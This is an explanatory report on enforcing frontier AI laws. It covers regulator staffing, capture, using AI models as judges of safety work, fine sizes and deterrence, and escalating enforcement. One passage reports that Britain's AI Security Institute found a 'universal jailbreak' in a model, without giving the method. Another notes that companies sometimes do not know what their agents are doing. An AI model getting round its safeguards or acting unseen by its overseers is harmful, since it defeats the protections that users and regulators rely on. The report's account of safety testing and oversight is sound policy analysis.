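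Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the compliance and safety units combined, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The first two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, and all three come from people who want strong enforcement. Still, the two units had only 72 people in July. Even if the Commission gets the 38 extra posts it has requested for 2027 and gives them all to these units, they will have 110.

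Without more staff, the Office has to take much of what companies tell it on trust. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

The unit that oversees the most capable models also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU technology policy, but has not worked directly on AI safety. Such experience may matter less for the unit's head than for the people who review its evidence.

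### Pay, secondments and shared expertise

The AI Office recruits slowly, largely because the EU's rigid salary scales make it hard to compete with private AI pay, according to Dagens PS. It also lost at least two staff to Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, Transformer reports. The British institute can pay technical staff an allowance on top of civil-service salaries, and has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. A government package gives it another £120 million, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

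Regulators will not match what leading developers pay, but they can narrow the gap. In 1989, Congress exempted several bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale, and the banks they supervise pay much of the cost. New York's levy on developers could fund salaries the same way if the state let its AI office depart from normal pay grades.

Secondments are another way to get expertise. Britain's Takeover Panel, which regulates company takeovers, borrows staff from law firms and banks for about two years at a time. The Panel gets people who know current practice, and they return to their employers with a better understanding of the rules. This would be riskier for an AI regulator, because there are so few developers that someone on loan from one would often be judging their own employer or a direct rival. Borrowing from universities, testing organisations or other governments would avoid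 the most direct conflicts of interest, although many of those people hope to work for a developer one day.

Governments can also pool their expertise and legal powers. The EU's Scientific Panel advises national authorities as well as the AI Office, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). A more useful partnership might be with Britain, whose institute has skilled testers but no legal right of access. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Commission could have demanded access to that version if its powers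 had already applied, but it has fewer people who could have broken the safeguards. The Commission and the institute would need a confidentiality agreement before working on the same model, since developers will object to their secrets passing between governments.

### Regulatory capture

Each of these arrangements brings the regulator closer to the industry and so risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few firms each have a lot at stake in a regulator's decisions and lobby hard, while each member of the public has too little at stake to organise.

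Officials who learn almost everything they know about a technology from the companies that build it may come to share those companies' view of which risks are realistic, even without bribes or job offers. A regulator with too few experts may even let a company's own staff do the checking, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials who later work for industry are more lenient regulators. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, probably because law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. But Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to the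 firms that later hired them.

AI officials look more like the patent examiners than the prosecutors. A law firm that hires a tough prosecutor gains a skill it can sell to clients, whereas an AI evaluator's most likely next employer is one of the companies whose models they evaluate. Banning evaluators from joining those companies for a year or two would reduce the temptation to favour them, but it would also put off some of the candidates the regulator most needs. American bank regulators limit how long the same person can lead the team supervising a large bank, usually to about five years. This breaks up cosy relationships without restricting anyone's career, but the team loses what that person knew about the bank.

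### Using AI models as judges

If experts are scarce and may have divided loyalties, a regulator might ask an AI model to judge a developer's safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured a related skill, telling good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The study used 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

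Other researchers' scores agreed with that choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than guessing, and no other model clearly beat chance. Fable 5 was the only model whose judgment improved with more reasoning in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried. In the main format, its agreement rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. A model can evidently be very good at mathematics and software without being a good judge of safety research.

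Some of the models' mistakes would cause problems for a regulator. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that neatly answered the question posed. A model reviewing safety cases this way might favor a polished answer to an official's question over a sound one.

The experts did not agree much at first either. They agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their scores and Baig and colleagues removed the less confident judgments, agreement rose to 68%. A regulator that asks a single expert may therefore get an opinion that another expert would reverse. It would do better to have several experts judge separately and then discuss their differences, and to give little weight to any opinion an expert is unsure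 of.

*TASTE* measures agreement about which research looks promising, not whether a safety argument is correct. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, whereas a regulator would have weeks.

AI models are more useful to a regulator where an official can check the answer. A model can compare a safety case with a developer's test logs and list the claims that no test supports, as with stage 3 in the example. The official can then look up each item. The model may miss some, as Anthropic's AI agent did in its first search for incidents. The regulator would also have to consider who built the model. If it used Fable 5 to review a safety case from Anthropic, it would be relying on a model built by the company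 under review.

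## How large must a penalty be to deter?

A regulator can discover a breach, understand it and prove it, and still have little influence on the next developer if breaking the rule is worth more than the fine. Economists usually start from a simple condition. A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × f > G

where p is the chance that an authority catches and sanctions it, f is the sanction, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

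The economist Gary Becker worked out the theory of how large a penalty must be to deter in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else (Becker, 1974). If an offender keeps the gain G and has to pay a fine f with probability p, the expected utility is p·U(G − f) + (1 − p)·U(G), where U(x) is the utility of ending up with x. For a company that is indifferent to risk, only the average outcome, G − pf, matters, so the breach loses money on average once pf is larger than G.

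### A developer with a turnover of 40 billion

Suppose a developer has promised outside tests of its next model and is considering skipping them to release sooner. It is larger than the company in the earlier example, with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, or $40 billion when applying the American laws. It estimates a 50% chance that an authority learns about the skipped tests and, if so, a 50% chance that the authority proves the breach and imposes a penalty. The overall chance of a penalty is therefore 25%.

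| Law | Sanction | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, maximum fine of 3% | €1.2 billion | €300 million |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, 30 days at $3 million | $90 million | $22.5 million |

This company takes in about $110 million a day. The EU's maximum fine deters gains worth less than three days of revenue, the New York proposal deters gains worth about five hours of revenue, and the California penalty deters gains worth about three minutes of revenue. A California court could find several violations, but even the penalties for ten would deter gains of only $2.5 million.

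The relevant gain is extra profit, not revenue, and nobody outside the company can observe it. Suppose that releasing the model three months before a rival's raises the company's revenue by 10% for one quarter, or €1 billion, and that half of this is profit. If the chance of a sanction is 25%, deterring the company from pursuing this €500 million gain would take a fine of more than €2 billion, which the AI Act doesn't allow. With the maximum fine, the chance of a sanction would have to exceed 42%.

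A lead could be worth far more than that if customers build their products on the first model and then stay with it, or if the company uses the model to speed up its own research. It could also be worth almost nothing if the rival releases a better model a week later. The company has to guess the value of its lead too, and if it guesses too high, a larger fine is needed to deter it.

A fine deters more if the authority can also take away the company's gain. The company would then risk losing €1.2 billion plus whatever it had gained, so the EU's maximum fine would deter violations that earn the company up to €400 million.

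### Why the likely fine is smaller

These figures assume the maximum fine, which a company has little reason to expect for a first breach. The European Commission must keep the fine proportionate, and a court can reduce it. If the company expected a fine of €120 million, a tenth of the maximum, the fine would deter only breaches worth up to €30 million to it.

Shimshack and Ward (2018), two economists who study environmental enforcement, note that sanctions also expose a regulator to pressure from industry, politicians and local communities. An agency with few lawyers may prefer a small fine that nobody appeals.

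A fine also deters less the later it comes. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine of €1.2 billion in five years' time costs it about €745 million today. A 25% chance of that fine deters violations that would gain the company up to about €186 million. But a finding that it broke a safety law could also bring private lawsuits and drive away customers, and the table leaves out both.

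### Catching more breaches or fining them more heavily

In theory, a 25% chance of a €1.2 billion fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a €600 million one. Becker pointed out that the first option is cheaper for the state, because investigators and courts cost money while a fine only transfers it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. But Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh.

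The law limits how far AI regulators can raise the fine, but they can raise the chance of a sanction. If better reporting and more whistleblowers raised that chance from 25% to 50%, the EU's maximum fine would deter gains of up to €600 million without any change in the law.

Becker also showed that offenders who dislike risk respond more to a larger fine, while those who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of getting caught. It isn't obvious which kind runs AI companies. The legal scholar John Coffee cites experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks when they decided in small groups than when they decided alone, though groups may just be more optimistic about their chances. Either way, a larger fine does little to deter a team that thinks it will never get caught.

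### The deterrence trap

A fine large enough to deter may be more than the company can pay. Coffee (1981) called this the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. In one of his examples, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by breaking the law, with an 8% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million, which is more than the company is worth. The threat of prison may still deter a person who can't pay a fine, but courts can't imprison a company.

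Coffee's "deterrence trap", in which the fine needed to deter a company is more than it can pay, is most likely to arise when breaches are easy to hide. Coffee contrasts price-fixing, which involves several companies and therefore many potential witnesses, with safety violations inside a single firm. Victims of an unsafe product may never learn what harmed them, and the staff involved can tell themselves that they made a reasonable judgment. Skipping or weakening a safety test is much closer to this kind of violation than to price-fixing.

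For the developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the legal maximum limits the fine well before its ability to pay would. A young developer with a turnover below €500 million faces an EU maximum of €15 million, which deters gains of up to €3.75 million if the chance of being fined is 25%. Investors might value that developer at tens of billions because of the model it is about to release. It could then pay much more than €15 million, but the law ties the maximum fine to its turnover in the previous year.

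The state may also be unwilling to impose a fine the company could pay. A very large fine hurts shareholders who knew nothing about the breach, and perhaps employees and customers too. Coffee calls this "overspill" and expects it to make judges reluctant to impose such fines. His best-known remedy is the "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. The fine could then be much larger without using up the cash that pays staff, although it would still fall on innocent shareholders. An equity fine might suit a developer with a high valuation and little spare cash, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the two state laws provide for one.

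### When the harm is larger than the company

The same limit weakens any penalty imposed only after harm occurs. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion could spend €100 million on a safeguard that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world €1 trillion. The safeguard prevents an average of €1 billion in harm, ten times its price. But the company can lose at most the €50 billion it is worth, so even if it were certain to lose everything after a disaster, its average loss without the safeguard would be only €50 million, half of what the safeguard costs.

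Raising the fine for causing a disaster makes no difference here, because the company already stands to lose all it has. A fine for leaving out the safeguard, whether or not a disaster follows, can deter the company, because the fine only has to outweigh the €100 million it saves, rather than the €1 trillion of harm. At a 25% chance of sanction, a fine above €400 million would be enough, and the EU could impose that on a developer with a turnover of €40 billion. This is a strong argument for duties to test, report and follow a safety framework, which an authority can enforce before anyone gets hurt.

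### Daily penalties

Daily penalties deter best when the breach is easy to detect. If a regulator has demanded a memo and not received it, the chance of a sanction may be close to 100%. A penalty of $3 million a day would then deter a delay worth almost that much per day to the company.

If a hidden breach has a 25% chance of being sanctioned, a penalty of $3 million a day deters it only when the company gains less than $750,000 a day from the breach. That penalty is also less than 3% of daily revenue for a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, so the company might pay it for weeks to protect an important release.

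### Personal liability

Becker's condition assumes that a company acts like a single person who cares only about its profits. Coffee objects that managers have goals of their own. In one of his examples, the authorities have a 40% chance of catching a breach, which is more risk than the company wants to take. But a manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of missing a profit target and losing their job, so they may well break the law against the company's interests.

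One of Coffee's real cases involves Ford engineers who tinkered with cars during federal emissions tests. Ford paid $7 million in penalties, though Coffee doubts that senior management would have approved of the tinkering. An AI developer's staff could face a similar temptation if a release date depended on a test result. They could pick easier questions, or stop testing once the score fell below the danger threshold.

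Economists usually reply that a company facing a large enough fine will police its own staff. Coffee is sceptical, because employees can hide misconduct from their employer too, and a company that doesn't expect a large fine has little reason to look for it. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (1980), he argued for concentrating on the individual decision-maker, but a year later he recommended pursuing the company and the individual together. If an authority punished only individuals, a company could replace the culprit and keep the profit. Prosecutors can also use the same evidence against both, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others in exchange for leniency.

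A personal fine may not deter much if the company reimburses it, but an employer can't serve a manager's prison sentence. Prison is a better penalty for lies and concealment than for errors of judgment. Evaluators would probably take other jobs if they risked prison for wrongly predicting what a new model could do, but if they risked it only for falsifying results, they could avoid it by being honest. The senior officer's certification that PYMNTS describes in the RAISE Act 2.0 would deter false filings only if the officer faced personal consequences for signing one.

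### Loss of market access

Losing a market can cost a developer far more than a fine. If the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's €40 billion annual turnover, sales there bring in about €670 million a month. If half of that is profit, keeping all its models off the EU market for four months would cost the developer more than the maximum fine. The loss from withdrawing a single model depends on how much that model earns, so it is largest for the models the developer was most tempted to release early. Withdrawal also stops the developer from gaining any further from skipping the tests.

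Forcing a developer to withdraw a model harms third parties even more than a fine does. Every hospital, bank or software company that relies on the model loses it at once, and many of them will complain to the government. If the developer expects the authority to give in, the threat of withdrawal will do little to deter it, however much a withdrawal would cost.

### Fines at American paper mills

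No one has yet measured whether fines deter frontier AI developers, but there is good evidence from American paper mills. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so regulators could see violations without sending an inspector. In those years, regulators imposed 24 fines for these violations, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

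Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely each mill was to break its limits with and without a recent fine in the same state. They controlled for production, local conditions, past emissions and regulators' tendency to inspect the worst mills more often. An additional fine reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of this reduction came from mills that had not been fined, which responded almost as strongly as the one that had. In the second year, the statewide reduction fell to about 27%. Formal orders and notices that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect.

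The size of the fines doesn't easily explain these results. The mills committed 423 recorded violations, so regulators imposed one fine for every 18, and the average cost per violation was about $2,700. Even so, only slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. The mills may have gained very little from exceeding the limits. They may also have feared bad publicity or worse relations with the regulator; Shimshack and Ward mention both possibilities. Shimshack and Ward's main explanation is that mills don't know how strict a regulator is and use each fine to update their estimate. AI developers could likewise come to expect strict enforcement after a first fine against one of them, or lax enforcement after a long series of unpunished breaches.

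The study covers only 24 fines, and regulators did not choose at random when to impose them. Violations were already rare, so a two-thirds reduction is a small number of violations. The mills reported their own emissions, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reports changed when an inspector was present. They also note that employees risked prison for falsifying a report but not for letting a mill exceed its limits.

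Shimshack and Ward's study provides only weak evidence on whether larger fines deter more. A 1% larger fine was associated with 0.11% fewer violations, which implies that doubling a fine reduces violations by about 7%. But *Certainty of Punishment* points out that the study did not formally compare the effect of a more certain penalty with that of a larger one.

### Publicising violations

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces for safety, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties. Its regional offices set the cutoff at $40,000 or $45,000. A workplace fined just above the cutoff should be much like one fined just below it, except that it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this comparison to measure the effect of publicity separately from that of the fine.

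A press release about one workplace's violations led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), other research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, so a press release about a neighbour apparently reduced a workplace's violations more than an inspection did.

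The 73% estimate is uncertain. OSHA's offices did not follow the cutoff strictly, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. According to Johnson's online appendix, inspectors found about 2.3 violations per visit at workplaces near one just below the cutoff, and 0.4 fewer (17%) at workplaces near one just above it. Dividing 0.4 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, which is the 73% reduction. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as low as about 19%. The estimated effect also shrank with distance, to 30% within 50 kilometres.

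Publicity reduced violations only where workers had bargaining power. In counties with an above-average share of unionised workplaces, a press release prevented nearly 1.8 violations per inspection, while it had no effect in the other counties. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

AI researchers rarely have unions, but they are scarce and can easily move to a rival, which may give them similar leverage. However, publicity would probably add less in the AI industry because journalists already follow the leading developers closely, whereas few people would have heard about a safety violation at a local factory without OSHA's press release. An announcement about an AI developer would have to reveal something new, such as the engineer's memo in the earlier example.

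### Combining fines with inspections and advice

Research on corporate offences in general is less encouraging about fines alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offences by companies, and not in every type of study. Mixtures consistently reduced offences by both companies and individuals.

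An earlier review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), explains some of the uncertainty. It found that most estimates for punitive sanctions pointed towards deterrence, but few were statistically significant. The least rigorous studies tended to find the largest effects, and some studies measured only what people said they would do in an imagined situation. An insignificant result may just mean that the study was too small or the fines it covered were trivial, so it doesn't show that fines fail.

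The evaluation organisation 3ie gives the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues a "high" confidence rating and the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a "low" one. The finding about mixtures rests on the lower-rated review. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) welcomed that review as long overdue but acknowledged that the available studies limited most of its tests.

The paper mill evidence can be reconciled with these reviews because regulators there combined fines with monthly reports and inspected each mill about once a year. A mill that exceeded its limits could expect the regulator to know within weeks, even if a fine was unlikely, whereas a developer that skips a safety test can hope that the regulator never finds out.

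## When does keeping severe powers in reserve secure cooperation?

The American paper mills responded strongly to fines even though regulators imposed only one for every 18 violations. A penalty that regulators seldom use can evidently keep many firms compliant, at least where breaches are discovered. Under the theory of responsive regulation, which makes this a strategy, a regulator should start with persuasion and then escalate or relent according to the firm's conduct.

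The theory is named after *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book by the lawyer Ayres and the criminologist Braithwaite. Braithwaite had already set out its main parts in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990). He had studied how coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes dealt with their regulators, and came to think that most managers want both to make money and to obey the law, and that either motive may be stronger on a given day.

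Managers motivated by money will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. A regulator that mostly punishes will antagonise managers who meant to comply, and will spend its budget on lawyers. Braithwaite remarks that a very punitive mine inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. Officials can't tell in advance what motivates a manager, so he advises them to try persuasion first and choose the next step based on the firm's response.

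### The enforcement pyramid

An enforcement pyramid is an ordered set of responses, from frequent persuasion at the base to rare, severe sanctions at the top. In Braithwaite's example, the regulator first tries to persuade the firm. If the firm still doesn't comply, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence, and finally revocation. The regulator is forgiving once the firm starts complying. Other industries would need different steps.

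Some regulators have the most severe sanction and little else. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only effective sanction is to take a television station off the air. Hardly anyone would accept that for a minor breach, so the station can safely ignore the regulator most of the time. Ayres and Braithwaite see the same problem in criminal justice, where many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers if the penalty is mandatory prison.

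Suppose an AI authority could either send a developer a warning letter or take its model off the market. A developer that reported an incident four days late would expect only the letter. It would probably expect the same after three late reports, or after leaving out some embarrassing details. A modest fine would suit these breaches much better, because the developer could believe the authority would impose it.

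Intermediate steps also give firms less reason to stall. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1985 model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a firm may hold out even when complying would cost less than the penalty, because negotiating postpones the expense and may win concessions. The firm gains much less from holding out if the penalty grows while it negotiates.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid, for a whole industry. At its base, companies regulate themselves. One step up is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state punishes breaches. At the next two levels, the government writes the rules, and punishment is discretionary at the lower level and mandatory at the top. California's SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation, but no authority approves a developer's framework before it takes effect.

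The threat of moving up this second pyramid gives companies a reason to police one another. An industry association may press a careless member to improve because a stricter law would hurt all its members. The signatories of the White House Accord have some reason to do the same, since the Accord raises the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

### Speaking softly

The theory's boldest claim is that a more severe last resort lets a regulator be gentler. If a firm knows that the regulator could eventually close it down, a polite request may be enough to get it to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite call such a regulator a "benign big gun".

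The idea came partly from a study in which Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could shut down a broadcaster by revoking its licence, but observers described its method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

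This shows that severe powers and mild conduct often go together, but Braithwaite concedes that the data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency may also be mild because its powers are too drastic to use in almost any case, which is the television regulator's problem, or because it has grown too close to the firms it oversees.

A firm's beliefs about the regulator matter more than the regulator's legal powers. In the early 1980s, the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water-pollution inspectors who could threaten only tiny fines. They emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make prosecution seem inevitable for anyone who did not comply. Such a bluff works until a firm tests it. The regulator can also expose the bluff, as the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal did in 1987 when he called his own agency "a toothless tiger"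 because of gaps in its legislation. AI developers have good lawyers who can read Article 101, so bluffing is unlikely to work on them for long.

Speaking softly also makes people more willing to talk to officials, which matters particularly to an AI regulator. In the nursing homes Braithwaite studied in Australia and the United States, inspectors rarely finished a visit without a tip-off from staff. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and suggest that the company would pay if the inspector insisted.

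A developer's safety staff might use the AI Office in the same way. An engineer who has failed to get a test postponed could mention it in a technical dialogue, hoping the Office will ask for more time. But this works only if managers fear the Office enough to agree when it asks.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

The political scientist John Scholz (1984) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone has a conscience. He modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating the other but both do badly if both cheat. The firm can comply or evade, and the regulator can cooperate by being flexible and helpful, or it can punish.

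With the payoffs game theorists usually use, a firm gets 5 for evading and 3 for complying if the regulator cooperates. If the regulator punishes, the firm gets 1 for evading and 0 for complying. The regulator's payoffs mirror these. In a single round, the firm does better by evading and the regulator by punishing, whatever the other does, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

If the game is repeated, the regulator can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the firm's previous move. The firm's best strategy then depends on how much it values future payoffs. Let w be the weight it gives each round relative to the one before, so that a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3w today.

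| Firm's plan | Payoffs | Total value | If w = 0.6 | If w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 3, 3, 3, 3 ... | 3/(1 − w) | 7.5 | 15 |
| Always evade | 5, 1, 1, 1 ... | 5 + w/(1 − w) | 6.5 | 9 |
| Evade every other round | 5, 0, 5, 0 ... | 5/(1 − w²) | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Complying beats constant evasion once w reaches one half. But a forgiving regulator must also deter the firm in the last row, which evades, takes its punishment, returns to complying and then evades again. By evading once, this firm gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). Complying is therefore at least as good only if 3w is at least 2, so w must be at least two-thirds.

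A company may give the future a low weight, w, because it is impatient or because it doubts that there will be a next round. If it discounts each round by 5% and sees a 65% chance that its dealings with the regulator will continue on the same terms, w is 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62. That is too low to secure cooperation, even though the company is quite patient.

Cooperation also depends on the length of a round, which is the time the regulator takes to respond to a breach. Suppose a developer gives next year 0.8 times the weight of this year. If the regulator responds within a year, the condition for cooperation holds. If it takes two years, the punishment's weight falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the developer does better to evade. A small sanction within a few months may therefore encourage cooperation more than the same sanction at the end of a long case.

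Braithwaite accepts the main result but points out that Scholz's model implies that the players are equally powerful. Punishing a large developer may hurt a regulator with 38 safety staff much more than it hurts the developer. If the developer knows this, it may not expect the regulator to play tit-for-tat.

### A race towards one decisive release

The calculation assumes that cheating is worth the same in every round. But a developer may believe that one release will decide who leads the industry. Suppose cheating on this release is worth 20 instead of 5, and the payoffs in later rounds are unchanged.

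The developer gains 17 by evading now. Under tit-for-tat it then loses at most 3, because the regulator forgives it after one round of punishment, so complying is never the better choice, however patient the developer is. Even if the regulator never forgave, the developer would lose only 2 in each later round, which deters evasion only if w is at least 17/19, or about 0.89.

A severe last resort can fill this gap. If a punished round cost the developer 22, a developer with a w of 0.8 would comply, because 0.8 × 22 is more than 17. So the benign big gun makes the most sense where a single breach could be very profitable. It still fails if the developer expects to be beyond the regulator's reach after the release, perhaps because so many businesses and government departments would soon depend on the model that nobody would dare to withdraw it. If that expectation reduced w to 0.1, the punishment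 would have to cost more than 170.

Competition makes cooperation harder still, because a developer that complies while a competitor skips its tests may lose customers to that competitor. If this cuts the value of complying from 3 to 2, a developer that evades gains 3 in the current round and loses at most 2 in the next, so tit-for-tat fails no matter how patient the developer is. A regulator that lets one developer get away with a breach may therefore lose the cooperation of the others, even if they would have preferred everyone to run the tests.

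### Missed breaches and false alarms

Tit-for-tat also assumes that the regulator always sees what the firm did. If the regulator notices an evasion only with probability p, the expected loss from evading falls from 3w to 3pw, and the firm does at least as well by complying only if pw is at least two-thirds. The developer in the earlier example put its chance of a penalty at 25%. If p were that low, no firm in this game would comply, even one that cared about the future as much as the present.

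Harsher punishment can make up for poor visibility here too. If w is 0.9 and the chance of punishment is 25%, the firm would have to lose about 9 in a punished round instead of 3.

The opposite mistake is to see evasion where there was none. Suppose both sides play tit-for-tat, and the regulator once wrongly concludes that the firm has evaded. The regulator punishes the firm. The firm retaliates in the next round, just as the regulator returns to cooperation, so the regulator punishes it again in the round after that. They keep alternating, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. If rare mistakes keep happening on both sides, they also spend some time in outright conflict, and the long-run average falls to 2.25.

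The usual remedy is to let some apparent breaches pass. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how often a player can do this before the other player gains by defecting. With these payoffs, a regulator facing a very patient firm can overlook up to a third of apparent evasions. An evasion the regulator never notices affects the firm in the same way as one it forgives, so a regulator that already misses a third of all evasions can't forgive any it notices without giving the firm a reason to evade.

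An AI regulator could easily misread a missing incident report. According to ECO, Commissioner Virkkunen said in November that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A developer that reports only three of four break-ins may not have found the fourth yet, as happened at Anthropic, or may be hiding it.

The lower steps of the pyramid help because they let the regulator check, with little effort, whether it has judged a developer's conduct correctly. Answering a request for information takes an innocent developer some staff time, and it can clear up the regulator's mistake before anyone retaliates. The request also gives a guilty developer a few more weeks, so it needs a short deadline.

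### Escalating fines for American air polluters

The strongest evidence for escalation comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), in which Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces air-pollution law. The agency labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators" and subjects them to larger fines and closer scrutiny until they resolve their violations.

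The researchers used data on inspections, violations, fines and investments in pollution controls to estimate how costly plants found each of these. They then simulated what plants would do if fines no longer depended on a plant's record. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Keeping damage at its actual level would require total fines to rise by 519%.

Escalation works by saving the heaviest fines for plants that keep violating. When fines are equal, plants that would have fixed the problem after a small fine pay much of the total, and the fines on the others are too small to make them invest in fixing it. Under escalation, even a small first fine gives a plant reason to comply, because it brings the plant closer to a large one.

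These figures come from a model of how plants behave, since escalation was never abolished in practice. They are also better evidence about the upper part of the pyramid than about its base. The agency escalated from small fines to larger ones, so the study doesn't show that friendly conversation would work as a first step. Among the paper mills, notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

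### More inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment on state inspectors in Gujarat. The regulator raised inspections to the legal minimum at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants and kept inspecting the others as it saw fit.

The regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the plants in the first group and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the limit, or to impose costly penalties. The plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

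The regulator could not impose ordinary fines itself, but it could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues examined records of about 10,000 dealings between the regulator and plants and found that the regulator kept its expensive sanctions largely for extreme polluters. A plant moderately over the limit had little to fear from another inspection. This is what Ayres and Braithwaite would predict for a regulator with a drastic final sanction and weak ones below it.

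The study also supports giving officials some choice over whom to inspect. Inspectors who chose for themselves were better at finding the worst plants, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that an extra inspection under the experiment cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary one. An AI regulator oversees so few companies that it can inspect them all, so its officials would instead choose which model or claim to examine closely. They would need good information to choose well, because a badly designed test for biological weapons would probably be harder to spot than the worst polluters in Gujarat were.

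### A review of responsive regulation

Neither study tested the whole theory. Jeroen van der Heijden, a professor of regulatory practice, looked for research that had tested all of it, and summarised the results in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*. From more than 1,000 journal articles citing Ayres and Braithwaite's book, he selected 30 that had directly observed how responsive regulation performed. They covered 24 separate cases.

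Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended on how officials applied it or on other reforms, or there was no difference. Eight against six is about what one would expect if responsive regulation made no difference on average. But the count doesn't reflect the size of the effects, and half of the favourable results came without figures. The successes ranged from higher sales-tax revenue in Florida to slightly better compliance with human-rights standards among clothing manufacturers.

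Braithwaite views the evidence more favourably. Among other work, he cites the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found that mixtures of approaches reduce corporate offences. This finding supports combining persuasion with punishment, but it doesn't show that a regulator should use them in a particular order. Braithwaite now considers flexible listening more fundamental than the pyramid.

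Van der Heijden's review finds that the strategy tends to work better when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, when the firm plans for the long term, and when the industry knows that the regulator will follow through. These conditions fit the repeated-game model. Firms also respond better if the regulator explains its strategy at the start, because some otherwise see escalation as bullying.

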